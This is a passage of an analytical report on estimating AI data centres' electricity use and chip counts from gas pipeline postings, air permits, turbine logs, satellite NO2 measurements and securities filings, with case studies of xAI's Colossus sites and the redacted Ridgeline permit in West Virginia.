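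| Entergy, Louisiana | 250,000 | 1,100 MW | Pipeline capacity that a utility has reserved |

S&P Global reported the Prime figure. Because it is a forecast of use, it should be closer to the eventual load than a contract maximum would be, if Prime builds on schedule.

The Entergy contract runs from February 2028 to January 2048. Bloomberg's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) says the contract will support projects such as Meta's data center in Richland Parish. The shipper is Entergy, so searching the pipeline's index for Meta's name won't find the contract. Entergy can also burn the gas to serve other customers, so the contract alone isn't enough to assign all 1,100 MW to Meta.

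### Pipelines within one state

CloudBurst's gas is to come through the Oasis Pipeline, which runs entirely within Texas. FERC's posting rules for interstate pipelines don't apply to gas that stays in the state, so outsiders may never see a daily delivery figure for the campus.

FERC tried to close this gap with *Pipeline Posting Requirements under Section 23 of the Natural Gas Act* (2008), which required major intrastate pipelines to post their design capacity and daily scheduled volumes. The rule covered pipelines that deliver more than 50 million MMBtu a year, and delivery points that can take more than 15,000 MMBtu a day. At 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, 15,000 MMBtu a day would run a 66 MW plant, so nearly every large data center plant on a major Texas pipeline would have had a public record of its scheduled gas volumes.

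The Texas Pipeline Association and the state's pipeline regulator sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down on October 24, 2011. The dispute was over a 2005 law that required FERC to make the interstate gas market more transparent and let it collect information from "any market participant." FERC argued that large intrastate pipelines take part in that market because they connect to interstate lines and share the same trading hubs. It also argued that the law would have achieved little if it covered only interstate pipelines, which already had to post this information.

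In *Texas Pipeline Association versus Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Smith, 2011), the court disagreed because the Natural Gas Act begins by excluding transportation within a state, and that exclusion covers the whole act, including the 2005 addition. The addition still had a purpose, since it gave the existing posting rules a firmer legal basis and could reach gas importers and exporters.

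FERC probably understood the gas market better than the court did, but the court's reading of the statute seems sound. Because the judges found the law unambiguous, a new rule would face the same objection even if FERC justified it better. Congress would have to change the act, or Texas would have to require the postings itself.

Intrastate pipelines still file some reports. FERC's *Contract Reporting Requirements of Intrastate Natural Gas Companies* (2010) created a quarterly report, Form 549D, for intrastate pipelines that provide certain services under federal jurisdiction. Carrying Texas gas to a Texas data center normally wouldn't be one of those services. Texas pipelines also file their rates with the state's Railroad Commission, which regulates pipelines. A tariff report in Railroad Commission of Texas' *GSD* (2025) gives the type of service and the fee terms, but shows "CONFIDENTIAL"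 in place of the customers' names.

### Gas marketers

Many large gas users have a marketer buy their gas. If the data center holds the pipeline contract and the marketer only manages it, the index of customers has to name both. If the marketer holds the contract and sells the gas at the data center's fence, the index names only the marketer.

An interstate pipeline has to post the gas it schedules to a delivery point, whoever the shipper is, even when the customer's name is hidden. An outsider who knows where a plant is should therefore search the list of delivery points by location before trying company names. This works best when the point serves only one site.

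### The Memphis utility and xAI

City gas utilities usually take gas from interstate pipelines and distribute it through their own pipes. The pipeline posts the total it delivers to the utility, which includes gas for homes and other businesses as well as any data center the utility serves.

Colossus 1 is in this position. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) says it is the only gas provider in Shelby County. In a fact sheet about xAI, MLGW (2024) reported signing a gas service agreement with the company and a separate agreement for firm use of the utility's gas pipeline. The second agreement suggests that xAI buys at least some of its gas elsewhere and pays the utility to carry it.

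The 12 turbines that xAI wants to keep at Colossus 1 would burn about 47,500 MMBtu a day at full output, assuming a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. That might stand out in the city's total on a mild day but would be much harder to find in January, when homes need heating.

When xAI's turbines became controversial, MLGW (2025) said it had no role in their use and no authority over them. As the gas supplier, however, it would normally meter the site's gas. A regulator could ask the utility for those readings, which no FERC rule requires it to publish, to find out how much the Colossus 1 turbines ran.

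The utility, MLGW, provides much less information about Colossus 2. A 2025 MLGW document describes the gas connection at the data center, on Tulane Road in Memphis, as a small domestic line. xAI had asked for more capacity, and the utility was still studying whether it could provide it. A domestic line couldn't feed a large turbine plant, which is consistent with Colossus 2 getting most of its power from Southaven. If the utility built a larger connection, xAI could also burn gas in Tennessee, and the Texas Gas postings for Southaven would no longer cover all the fuel used to power Colossus 2.

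## Estimating electrical load and computing power from the combined records

Southaven is unusually well documented for a plant that sells no power. Outsiders have a dated list of its turbines, a month of operating hours, daily gas deliveries and satellite measurements of its exhaust. These are enough to estimate how much electricity Colossus 2 used in the summer of 2026 and how many chips it was probably running. SpaceX has also disclosed how many chips it installed, which outsiders can use to check the estimate.

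### Capacity on the site

Adding up the rows in the appendix to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's July 2026 order gives this timeline:

| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity | Expected output at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 364 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 505 MW |
| April 30 | 43 | 1,041 MW | 970 MW |
| June 10 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 1,432 MW |
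| July 15 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 1,702 MW |

In the eleven weeks from March 24 to June 10, xAI added 930 MW, more than it had installed in the previous eight months.

The last two rows are slightly too high. According to Qiang and colleagues, the state amended the order in September, and the new appendix lists unit 53 as never delivered. The list in the July order, which the company and the regulator had both signed, showed this 30 MW turbine arriving on May 2. Without it, the site had 1,476 MW in June and 68 turbines with 1,746 MW in July.

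The amendment also changed which turbines stopped in August. It allowed two that had arrived in August 2025 to run until May 2027 and retired two from May 2026 ahead of schedule. The total was still 11 shutdowns, the number the company announced, which left 57 permitted turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of roughly 1,460 MW.

Estimates of total capacity can differ even when they count the same turbines, because they may use different ratings. By the appendix's dates, an average of 54 turbines were on the site from April through July, and Qiang and colleagues count the same number. The turbines' combined capacity averages about 1,350 MW using the order's ratings, but Qiang and colleagues get 1,473 MW because they rate many of the machines higher. The hours and output in their June table imply about 31 MW for a "Gen 6" TM2500, which the order lists at 25 MW. Both ratings could be right,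 because a manufacturer may rate the same turbine differently for different conditions, but the choice changes the total by 9 percent.

### How much of the capacity ran

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet emitted 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from April through July. Turbines without SCR made 78 percent of the electricity and emitted about 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, while turbines with SCR made the rest and emitted about 0.04. The fleet average is therefore about 0.37, and dividing 216 by 0.37 gives average generation of roughly 590 MW. That is 40 to 44 percent of the site's capacity, depending on whose ratings are used.

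Qiang and colleagues calculated the 216 kilograms by multiplying each turbine's capacity by its running time, an assumed output of 80 percent, a heat rate and an emission factor. No satellite or stack monitor measured the emissions, so they can't be used to measure electricity independently. Working backward from them only recovers the electricity the calculation started with, which was 1,726 gigawatt-hours over 122 days, or an average of 590 MW.

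The best evidence of electrical load is how long the turbines ran. On July 10, xAI's consultant gave the state the June running hours for units 1 to 60, which total 21,439. June has 720 hours, so on average about 30 of the 59 existing turbines were running. Seven didn't run at all.

Some turbine models ran much more than others. The 14 SMT-130s, which have SCR, ran 71 percent of the time. The seven Gen 6 TM2500s ran about 81 percent of the time, while the 12 Mitsubishi FT8s, which had arrived between late March and early May, ran only 12 percent. Some of the FT8s may have been waiting for a connection, and others may have been spares. A turbine's arrival date therefore does not reliably show when it began supplying the data center.

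The turbines that the log shows running at a typical moment in June had a combined capacity of about 800 MW by Qiang and colleagues' ratings, or about 700 MW by the order's, so the site can't have averaged much more than that for the month. At 80 percent output, the average would have been about 640 or 560 MW.

The four-month figure of 590 MW is less certain than the June figure because Qiang and colleagues had no operating hours for April, May or July. They assumed that each turbine model ran for the same share of the time as in June. They also tested the assumption that running turbines averaged 80 percent of their capacity. At 60 percent, the four-month average would be about 440 MW, and at full output about 740 MW.

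The gas deliveries from mid-July onward were enough for an average of 700 to 900 MW, which makes the low end less likely. If the turbines running in June averaged only 60 percent of capacity, the site made about 480 MW that month, and its output had to rise by nearly half or more within weeks. That is possible for a site that was still installing computers, but an average of 80 percent would require a smaller increase.

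Using the nameplate capacity as the load would have overstated the load by a factor of more than two in spring and by somewhat less in late summer.

### The satellite measurements

Satellites provide a test that doesn't depend on anything xAI or its consultant reported. They can measure the total amount of nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the two gases that make up NOx, above a patch of ground. This total is called a "column". Qiang and colleagues used two instruments, TEMPO, which scans North America hourly during daylight, and TROPOMI, which passes over once a day.

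For each TEMPO scan, they took the average column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the average over similar land 10 to 20 km away. They then compared this difference with the difference on the same dates and hours in 2024 and 2025. In April through July 2026, it was larger than in those earlier years by about 49 percent of the column normally found near the site (95 percent interval, about 26 to 74 percent).

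They used TROPOMI to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations, scoring each change against the location's usual variation from year to year. Southaven scored 4.6, and no other location scored above 1.8. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.7.

Several details point to the turbines as the cause:

- The increase was small through March, while the fleet was below 0.7 GW, and grew as xAI added turbines that spring.
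- The extra NO2 extended downwind of the site and was strongest in light winds, when exhaust lingers near its source.
- Two Tennessee Valley Authority gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times what they reported to produce it.
- Construction at the same site in 2025, before the turbines arrived, produced no detectable increase.

This is very good evidence that a large, growing source of NOx was running at Southaven, but much weaker evidence of how many megawatts the source produced. Each extra 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with a rise in the column, though the top of the 95 percent interval for the size of that rise is five times the bottom.

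Assuming that electricity rises in proportion to the NO2 column would have greatly overestimated the growth in load in late summer. In August and September, the NO2 increase was 2.4 times as large as in spring, although the site's capacity without SCR was only about 20 percent higher. Lighter winds explain about a third of the difference. The turbines probably also ran harder, as the gas deliveries suggest, but those deliveries imply at most 309 kilograms of NOx an hour, about 1.4 times the spring estimate.

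Satellites also miss smaller or cleaner plants. Qiang and colleagues put the detection threshold at about 100 kilograms of NOx an hour under the conditions at Southaven, or 150 for a good chance of detection. The turbines would emit the lower amount at a steady output of about 220 MW without SCR, whereas a plant with SCR could produce about 2,500 MW and stay below it. These thresholds are approximate because they rest on the same 216 kilograms an hour as the load estimate.

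The first turbines arrived at Southaven in August 2025, but the increase was statistically detectable only when the analysis included May 2026. By then, neighbors had been complaining about the noise for at least six months. At Abilene, where the turbines have SCR, the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero.

The satellite signal at Southaven will probably fade too once the permanent plant replaces the temporary turbines, even if Colossus 2 is using more electricity than before. The permanent plant may emit about 401 tons of NOx a year, or 42 kilograms an hour.

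The evidence from Colossus 1 is weaker. Qiang and colleagues compared September through November 2024, a few months after its first turbines arrived, with the same months of 2023. The increase was less than a quarter of that at Southaven in spring 2026, and its uncertainty interval extended to zero. The comparison also doesn't remove changes in emissions from TVA Allen, another gas plant 1.7 km from Colossus 1. Qiang and colleagues didn't attribute the increase to xAI, which seems right. A satellite study in 2024 could not have established that the data center was running on its own turbines.

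### From megawatts to chips

Some of the electricity from the turbines does not reach the chips. Qiang and colleagues allow 3 percent for losses at the power plant. Cooling takes much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates a facility's total power at peak from its "IT power", which covers only the computing hardware. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it multiplies IT power by a default of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Average overhead may be a little lower, because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days.

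The next step needs the power used per chip, which can be estimated from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the US public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 MW and a second of 110,000 GB300s using 220 MW. A later expansion would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW. The total is at least 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

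Epoch AI thinks these megawatts cover only the servers that hold the chips. It estimates IT power at 946 MW, about 14 percent higher, presumably because it includes networking and storage. That works out to about 2.15 kilowatts per chip.

The last adjustment is for chips that aren't working at full power. Newkirk and colleagues' figure for training servers, 70 to 80 percent of the rated maximum on average, is a reasonable starting point, though some of the chips at Colossus 2 do other work. The full calculation looks like this:

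| Step | April–July, low | April–July, high | Mid-July–September, low | Mid-July–September, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation | 590 MW | 590 MW | 700 MW | 900 MW |
| Subtract 3 percent losses | 572 MW | 572 MW | 679 MW | 873 MW |
| Divide by 1.4 (low) or 1.2 (high) for overhead | 409 MW | 477 MW | 485 MW | 728 MW |
| Divide by 2.15 kW per chip | 190,000 | 222,000 | 226,000 | 338,000 |
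| Adjust for chips at 80 percent (low) or 70 percent (high) of full power | 238,000 | 317,000 | 282,000 | 483,000 |

SpaceX's disclosures suggest that the site had 220,000 chips in early April and at least 440,000 once the expansion was finished. If the number rose in mid-June, it averaged about 305,000 from April through July. Both that average and the later 440,000 fall inside the calculated ranges, though near the top.

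This check is less independent than it looks, because the power per chip came from the same filing as the chip count. An outsider who didn't know the chip model would have had to guess that figure. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 340 MW of IT power for over 220,000 chips, or about 1.5 kW each. Using 1.5 kW for Colossus 2 would raise every chip count in the table by almost 40 percent.

Published chip counts also differ. Cleanview puts Colossus 2 at roughly 550,000 chips. That is at least 110,000 more than the combined total of the three groups of chips in the S-1, assuming the last group has the minimum number. Cleanview's count may include chips that xAI planned to install later.

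The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because newer chips do more work. Epoch AI converts each site's hardware into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2's 946 MW supports the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, while Colossus 1's 340 MW supports 276,000. Colossus 2 has about 45 percent more computing power per megawatt than Colossus 1. This difference can't be seen in gas and emissions data, because a turbine burns the same amount of fuel to generate a given amount of electricity, whichever chips it supplies.

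### Comparison with Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's 946 MW is about twice the 409 to 477 MW of IT load calculated for April through July. Most of the gap comes from the dates. Epoch AI built its timeline from satellite images, the S-1 and a model of the site's cooling equipment:

| Date of image | Epoch AI's IT power | Turbine capacity on the site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 405 MW | 1.7 |
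| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 576 MW | 2.4 |
| April 6 | 490 MW | 876 MW | 1.8 |
| June 15 | 946 MW | 1,476 MW | 1.6 |

If IT power jumped from 490 to 946 MW in mid-June, it averaged about 665 MW over the four months. The estimated load was 61 to 72 percent of that average.

The rest of the gap arises because Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers could draw, while the turbine records show how much they actually drew. Some chips were probably installed but not yet in use. The S-1, as quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), describes an agreement to rent computing at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, with capacity "ramping in May and June 2026".

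Epoch AI reports that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 would mean roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, called the last 220,000 chips the "next phase of expansion". The June figure depends on Epoch AI's inference that this phase was finished by June 15, which it based on cooling equipment that could support about 850 MW of IT power and turbines that could support about 900 MW.

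The gas deliveries support that conclusion. They imply an average IT load of 485 to 728 MW from mid-July. Without the expansion, the site would have had about 490 MW of IT power, so its computers would have had to run at essentially full power to reach even the bottom of that range. At least part of the expansion was almost certainly running by then.

Grid power doesn't explain the gap, because Cleanview reported in mid-2026 that Colossus 2 had no utility power. If it has since been connected to the grid, the turbine records will miss part of its load. That part can be large. Colossus 1 has 198 MW of turbines and 300 MW of grid power, according to Cleanview, so the turbines alone couldn't run its estimated 340 MW of computers. At Abilene, the first phase of on-site gas generation is 360.5 MW, while the data center had 824 MW of IT power in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers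 updates* (2026).

Batteries don't explain it either, because over a month they return slightly less energy than they take in and so can't make the average load higher than the average generation. xAI has bought about $1 billion of Tesla's Megapacks since 2024, including $269 million in April 2026, according to Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks*. These batteries can cover a sudden peak or a turbine failure, which lets a site run with fewer spare turbines.

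Spare turbines explain why the installed capacity was well above the IT power. It stayed at 1.6 to 2.4 times the IT power, so halving the installed capacity would have given a result within about a quarter of Epoch AI's IT power estimate each time. This rule is useful for an off-grid site with no chip disclosures, but it comes from one site, and Epoch AI used the turbines to check its own estimate. The ratio would probably be lower at a site with more reliable generators or a larger share of batteries.

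### Power for the next expansion

The combined records also show a power shortage ahead. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027. With the same allowance for overhead, the site would need 1,840 to 2,140 MW at peak. The permanent plant SpaceXAI is building will have a capacity of only about 1,200 MW, and the last temporary turbine has to stop by July 2027.

On these figures, xAI will need another 600 to 900 MW by that summer, not counting spares. It could connect the data center to the grid, build more turbines or run fewer chips than Epoch AI expects. Broadband Breakfast says the company is preparing for a fourth building, which would presumably add to the demand. An application for more permanent turbines or a larger utility connection would be the most useful new document to look for at this site.

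### Error budget

The table lists the main uncertainties in going from turbines to chips, with the records that would reduce them.

| Uncertainty | Size in these examples | Record that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turbines | One too many in the July order; up to 21 too few in a six-week-old count | Current unit list from the operator or regulator |
| Rating of each turbine | 1,350 or 1,473 MW for the same fleet | Manufacturer's data for the exact model |
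| Share of turbines running | About half in June | Operating log |
| Output while running | 60 to 100 percent of capacity | Generator meters; gas deliveries |
| Heat rate, when estimating from gas | 8,350 to 10,200 Btu per kWh for some TM2500s | Stack test that also measures fuel and output |
| Grid supply | None reported at Colossus 2; 300 MW at Colossus 1 | Utility agreement or bills |
| Cooling and other overhead | Total power 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power | Cooling equipment lists; separate meters for the computers |
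| Average power of the chips | 70 to 80 percent of maximum | Server power data |
| Maximum power per chip | About 1.5 to 2.15 kW if the model is unknown | Securities filing or purchase records |

A monthly total of the electricity generated would remove the first five uncertainties, and the turbines' operator must already have meters that record it. Even with that total and confirmation that the site had no grid supply, uncertainty about the overhead and the chips' average power would leave the highest estimate of the chip count about 1.3 times the lowest. If the chip model were also unknown, the highest estimate would be almost twice the lowest.

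## Confidentiality, company names and exemptions that limit the records

A company can lawfully keep some facts about its power plant out of public files. It can claim that details of the equipment are trade secrets, file under the name of an obscure subsidiary, or choose equipment that needs little or no air permitting. Trade-secret claims have the clearest limit, because the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emission data secret, and those data include much of what an outsider needs to estimate a plant's size.

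### What counts as emission data

Section 114(c) of the Act makes the information that EPA collects about air pollution public, unless a company shows that releasing it would reveal trade secrets. Emission data are public even if they are also a trade secret. EPA (2025) reprints its definition, which has three parts:

1. Information necessary to determine the identity, amount, frequency or concentration of what a source has emitted.
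2. The same information for what the source may legally emit, including, where necessary, "the manner or rate of operation of the source".
3. A general description of the source's location and nature, detailed enough to distinguish it from other sources.

In 1991 EPA listed the items it always treats as emission data. They include design capacity (EPA's example is the fuel a boiler burns at its maximum rate), the highest hourly operating rate, and how often and how long a source releases pollution. A turbine's heat input and running hours therefore count as emission data, and an outsider can estimate megawatts from them. The list doesn't mention electrical ratings, manufacturers or models, and EPA decides case by case whether those count.

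The list does include a stack's diameter and the speed and temperature of its exhaust. Anyone with those figures for every stack could count the stacks, so it would be hard to keep the number of turbines secret under EPA's policy.

That policy covers information EPA holds, but states issue most permits. EPA (2018) found that most state, local and tribal agencies use the federal rule as their basic reference. The Act makes the contents of a federal operating permit public even if the company claims they are confidential. However, a plant that stays below the emissions thresholds doesn't need one of these permits.

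### Virginia's confidentiality rules

Virginia's diesel permits cite section 10.1-1314 of the state code, *Owners to furnish plans, specifications and information*, which requires an owner to give the state plans and specifications on request. The state must keep confidential any secret processes or production methods, "except emission data". The next section, *Protection of trade secrets*, protects trade secrets more broadly, with the same exception. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Availability of information* makes emission data public "without exception" and requires the owner to justify keeping anything else confidential.

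In practice, engine details are easy to find. Virginia DEQ (2023) issued a permit to SI NVA02D, LLC, for 44 emergency generators in Manassas that lists the rating of every engine, for a total of about 128 MW. The permit limits the fleet to 3,390 engine-hours a year, or about 77 hours per engine. At the largest engines' emission rate, those hours would produce 99.17 tons of NOx, which is exactly the permit's annual limit and just below the 100-ton threshold for a federal operating permit. The developer almost certainly calculated the hours from the threshold, so they are a poor guide to how long it expects the engines to run.

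Actual running hours are harder to get, even though they are not secret. Each engine has an hour meter, and the owner must log its readings. Virginia's rule makes emission data public only if they are "in the possession of the department", so the public can't get the log until the state asks the owner for it.

### Ridgeline's redacted application

In March 2025 a company called Fundamental Data applied to build a gas turbine plant, the Ridgeline Facility, on a reclaimed coal mine in Tucker County, West Virginia. It gave the state a complete application and a public version with the plant's configuration and technical details of the turbines blacked out. Hundreds of people commented, and many asked for the missing information, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet*.

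According to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Notice of Appeal* (2025), the department's lawyers at first questioned the redactions, writing to Fundamental Data on April 25 that the blacked-out information might be emission data, and the department returned the application as incomplete. In its May 7 reply, *Confidential Business Information* (2025), Fundamental Data argued that the "source" was the whole plant, so the public was entitled to total emissions but not to figures for each turbine. It also argued that the number and configuration of its power sources were trade secrets, and that the state could set enforceable limits without publishing them.

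The last argument succeeded because West Virginia normally makes information essential to determining emissions public, but its rule lets the state accept a "non-confidential alternative", such as one total for all the turbines. The department accepted the company's claim on May 12.

Readers can still learn a good deal from the totals. The table combines the department's figures with the tonnage and start date from Fundamental Data's *Air Quality Permit Notice Ridgeline Facility*, which ran in a local newspaper.

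| Published figure | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 5,650 MMBtu of gas an hour | 565 MW at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh; 807 MW at 7,000 |
| 30.8 pounds of NOx an hour on gas | About 1.5 ppm |
| 99.35 tons of NOx a year | At most 6,450 hours at full output on gas |
| 30 million gallons of diesel storage | 38 days at full output without gas |
| Start planned for 2027 or 2028 | Approximate timing |

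The turbines will have equipment that uses their exhaust heat to make steam. If the steam drives more generators, as in a combined-cycle plant, the capacity is probably near the top of the range. The NOx limit would hold average output to about three-quarters of that capacity.

Marcellus Drilling News' *Antis Challenge Gas-Fired Data Center Approval in Tucker County, WV* gives a much larger output, 1,656 MW, which is at least twice what the plant could generate. The plant would produce that much only if it turned all the energy in its fuel, 5,650 MMBtu an hour, into electricity, so someone probably converted the heat input into megawatts and mistook it for electrical capacity.

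The redactions did much more to prevent outsiders from checking the pollution estimates. In their notice of appeal, the opponents complain that nobody could look up the equipment's combustion efficiency. This is a serious problem because the promised rate of 1.5 ppm is stricter than the 2 ppm limit at Colossus 1. Without a model name, outsiders can't compare that rate with tests of the same turbine elsewhere, as Qiang and colleagues did for the TM2500s at Southaven.

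Removing the redactions might not have identified the customer either. The department wrote that the application didn't include a data center and "was not definitive on the ultimate end user". By August 2026, the plans were for a complex of about 5 GW, far larger than the permitted plant (Patel 2026, *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia Clears*).

The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection received another redacted application, besides Ridgeline's, from TransGas Development Systems for an off-grid power plant in Mingo County.

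### The appeals over Ridgeline

Local and environmental groups appealed twice to the state's Air Quality Board, first over the draft permit and then over the final one. The board decided in September 2025 that it couldn't hear an appeal of a draft. In the appeal of the final permit, it let the groups' lawyer and expert see the unredacted application, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Tucker County residents condemn Air Quality Board refusal to reclassify air permit*. This was a sensible compromise, since it let an independent expert check the calculations without making the company publish its design.

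In February 2026, the board rejected the groups' arguments against the redactions and against treating Ridgeline as a minor source, Mountain Media News reported. It upheld one objection, writing that the plant's potential to emit "greatly exceeds the limits contained in the permit", and ordered extra stack tests, according to Schulz in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County*. The tests will take place only after the plant starts operating.

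Both cases then went to a state appeals court, which dismissed them on August 26, 2026, without deciding whether the redactions were lawful. In the case about the draft permit, the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Dismissal Order* (2026) held that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the final permit had made the dispute moot. The court said the groups could still raise the trade-secret question in their appeal of the final permit, but it dismissed that appeal the same day because the case belonged in the state's Supreme Court.

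The groups had warned that state law had conflicting provisions on where to appeal, according to the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Order* (2026) in the final-permit case. They had tried to file in both courts, but the Supreme Court didn't accept the filing, according to Howes (2026), in *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*. They planned to ask the Supreme Court to decide which court should hear their appeals.

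Seventeen months after the application, no court had ruled on the redactions. If an agency accepts a developer's secrecy claim, the developer can keep the information from the public throughout the period when it would be most useful as early warning, even if a court later rejects the claim.

### Subsidiaries and project names

EPA counts ownership as emission data, which can't be kept confidential, so a company can't black out the owner's name. But the owner can be a subsidiary whose name readers won't recognize. xAI used CTC Property LLC for the Colossus 1 permit and MZX Tech LLC for Southaven.

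Other records linked both names to xAI. CTC Property appeared in Solaris's joint venture announcement and on the Memphis permit, both public documents, so an outsider could match them at once. MZX bought the Southaven site, and an xAI executive wrote an email about running turbines there, but an outsider needed a records request to get that unpublished email and make the connection.

Virginia DEQ's list of data center permits has many such names, including Nova Mango Farms LLC. Some entries also include the parent company's name, such as "Digital Realty - Lemur Properties, LLC" and "Digital Realty - Porpoise Ventures LLC". SI NVA02D, the owner of the 44 generators in Manassas, is listed without a parent, but another entry reads "STACK Infrastructure Data Center - SI NVA06A LLC". STACK builds and leases data centers. Given the shared prefix, SI NVA02D and three other companies on the list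 are very likely STACK subsidiaries.

Similar company names are weaker evidence of a common developer and are only a reason to look further. One Loudoun County entry combines Iskander, Jamshid, Kaveh and Lohrasp Ventures, and another is for Darab Ventures. All five names come from the *Shahnameh*, the Persian national epic, so one developer may well have chosen them.

An outsider can test a suspected match in several ways:

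- **Land records:** The permit gives an address or coordinates, and county deeds show who bought the land and when.
- **Corporate records:** SI NVA02D's permit gives a Denver office and the name of a vice president, which a researcher can compare with filings by other companies.
- **Permit correspondence:** Emails published with Fundamental Data's letter include an address at another company, Prism Renewables. The state's evaluation also mentions that Western Pocahontas Land Company attended the site inspection.

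Disputes can also bring property records into the permit file. The state received letters questioning whether Fundamental Data controlled the Ridgeline site, so it asked the company for proof in July 2026, and the company supplied it (Schulz, 2026, *Proposed Tucker County Data Center Developer Provides Proof Of Property Ownership*).

Even a certain match may identify only the landlord. STACK and Digital Realty rent space to other companies, and an engine permit does not need to name the tenant whose chips are inside.

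### Exemptions that leave little or no air record

Mississippi's exemption for mobile turbines covered more capacity than most ordinary exemptions could. Ordinary exemptions still matter because they can leave few records or none.

Small sources, such as those below Virginia's 40-ton cutoff for NOx, usually need no permit. Splitting a plant into hundreds of small engines doesn't exempt it if the state adds up the whole site's emissions.

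Texas's prewritten permits can cover much larger plants. The first 360.5 MW at Abilene used them, and the registration file still discloses a lot. But some Texas permits by rule, including one for emergency generators, require no registration.

Fuel cells may not need a site permit in some places because they emit so little. In California, local air districts exempt some of them, and the manufacturer instead certifies the model to a state limit of 0.07 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour. The certificate does not list where customers install the equipment.

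The table gives estimates of how much capacity would fit under each limit, assuming that gas turbines and fuel cells run all year and that the turbines have a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh.

| Route | Capacity that would fit | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Small source, 40 tons of NOx | 8 MW of emergency diesels at 500 hours each; 10 MW of turbines at 25 ppm, or 120 MW at 2 ppm if the state counts controls | Often none |
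| Texas rule for emergency generators, 250 tons | 52 MW of diesels at 500 hours each; 260 MW at 100 hours | None required |
| Texas prewritten permit for turbines, 250 tons | 62 MW at 25 ppm; 770 MW at 2 ppm | Registration file |
| Fuel cells at California's certification limit | 130 MW within 40 tons; 815 MW within 250 tons | Certificate for the model |

These are upper limits, since another pollutant may reach its own threshold first. Ridgeline expects to emit almost three-quarters as much fine particle pollution as NOx. But for fuel cells, the NOx estimate is probably too low, because many emit well below California's limit. The 2.45 GW planned at Project Jupiter would emit about 750 tons a year at the limit, but less than 250 if its fuel cells emitted under a third of what the limit allows. The fuel cells would still need a lot of gas, so pipeline records could show what an air permit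 didn't.

### New laws and proposals

In 2025 West Virginia passed House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act, which created a state program to certify "microgrid" districts and large data centers. The Department of Environmental Protection says the law doesn't change its air permitting. But the law removed local authority over these power plants and data centers, according to Friends of Blackwater's *Fundamental Data LLC's Air Permit Application R13-3713*, a campaign page that opposed it. Residents often first see a site plan at a local zoning hearing. Without those hearings, the air permit becomes a more important source, and redactions in it do more damage.

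Other legislation would reduce utility regulation for suppliers that stay off the grid. New Hampshire passed such a law in 2025. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt off-grid suppliers that serve new large customers from federal power regulation. A company like xAI that generates only for itself already files little under those rules, so the bill would mostly affect independent companies that sell power to data centers. Generators would still need air permits, and interstate pipelines would still have to post their gas deliveries, because other laws require both.

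Two changes at EPA could matter more. Its proposal to end most greenhouse gas reporting would remove a yearly measure of fuel burned. In September 2025, EPA also said it would let developers start building the non-emitting parts of a site before they have an air permit. Virginia has its own memo on what developers may build before they get the permit. These early-construction policies shorten the warning a permit gives, though they don't reduce what it discloses.

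Virginia moved a little toward transparency in 2026, when its legislature required existing data centers to disclose information about their water use. *Data Center Siting & Transparency*, by Beall, Bolthouse and colleagues, who work for environmental groups, recommends that developers provide emissions, water and energy figures before a local government approves a project. It also recommends notifying the public when generators run. During the January 2026 winter storm, the state didn't know how many generators had started, a gap that such notices would fill.

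Beall and colleagues say that developers overuse non-disclosure agreements and press local governments to withhold information under improper exemptions from the public records law. A stricter rule on emission data wouldn't solve this, because local officials may have approved a project before the air agency has any data to release.

### The case for secrecy

Fundamental Data argues in its letter that rivals could copy its design, that it has signed confidentiality agreements with vendors, and that investors will avoid a state that can't protect their secrets. The letter doesn't explain how a rival would use the number of turbines. A competitor would plausibly want to know which manufacturer had promised early delivery, though, because the wait for new turbines is four to seven years.

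That harm seems bearable, since Vantage and the developers at Abilene named their turbine models in public files and still built their plants. A vendor's confidentiality agreement also can't determine whether something is emission data, because any company could then avoid the rule by signing a contract.

The letter also argues for speed, linking Ridgeline to competition with foreign adversaries in AI and requesting that the state continue its review without a pause. Checking the secrecy claim stopped the review clock for only 12 days, from April 25 to May 7.

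Site security is a better reason to withhold some documents. A drawing of fuel lines and electrical equipment could help a saboteur, and the public has little need for it. Total heat input and annual operating hours would help an attacker much less. Virginia's public permit list even includes Aerospace Data Facility-East, a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites.

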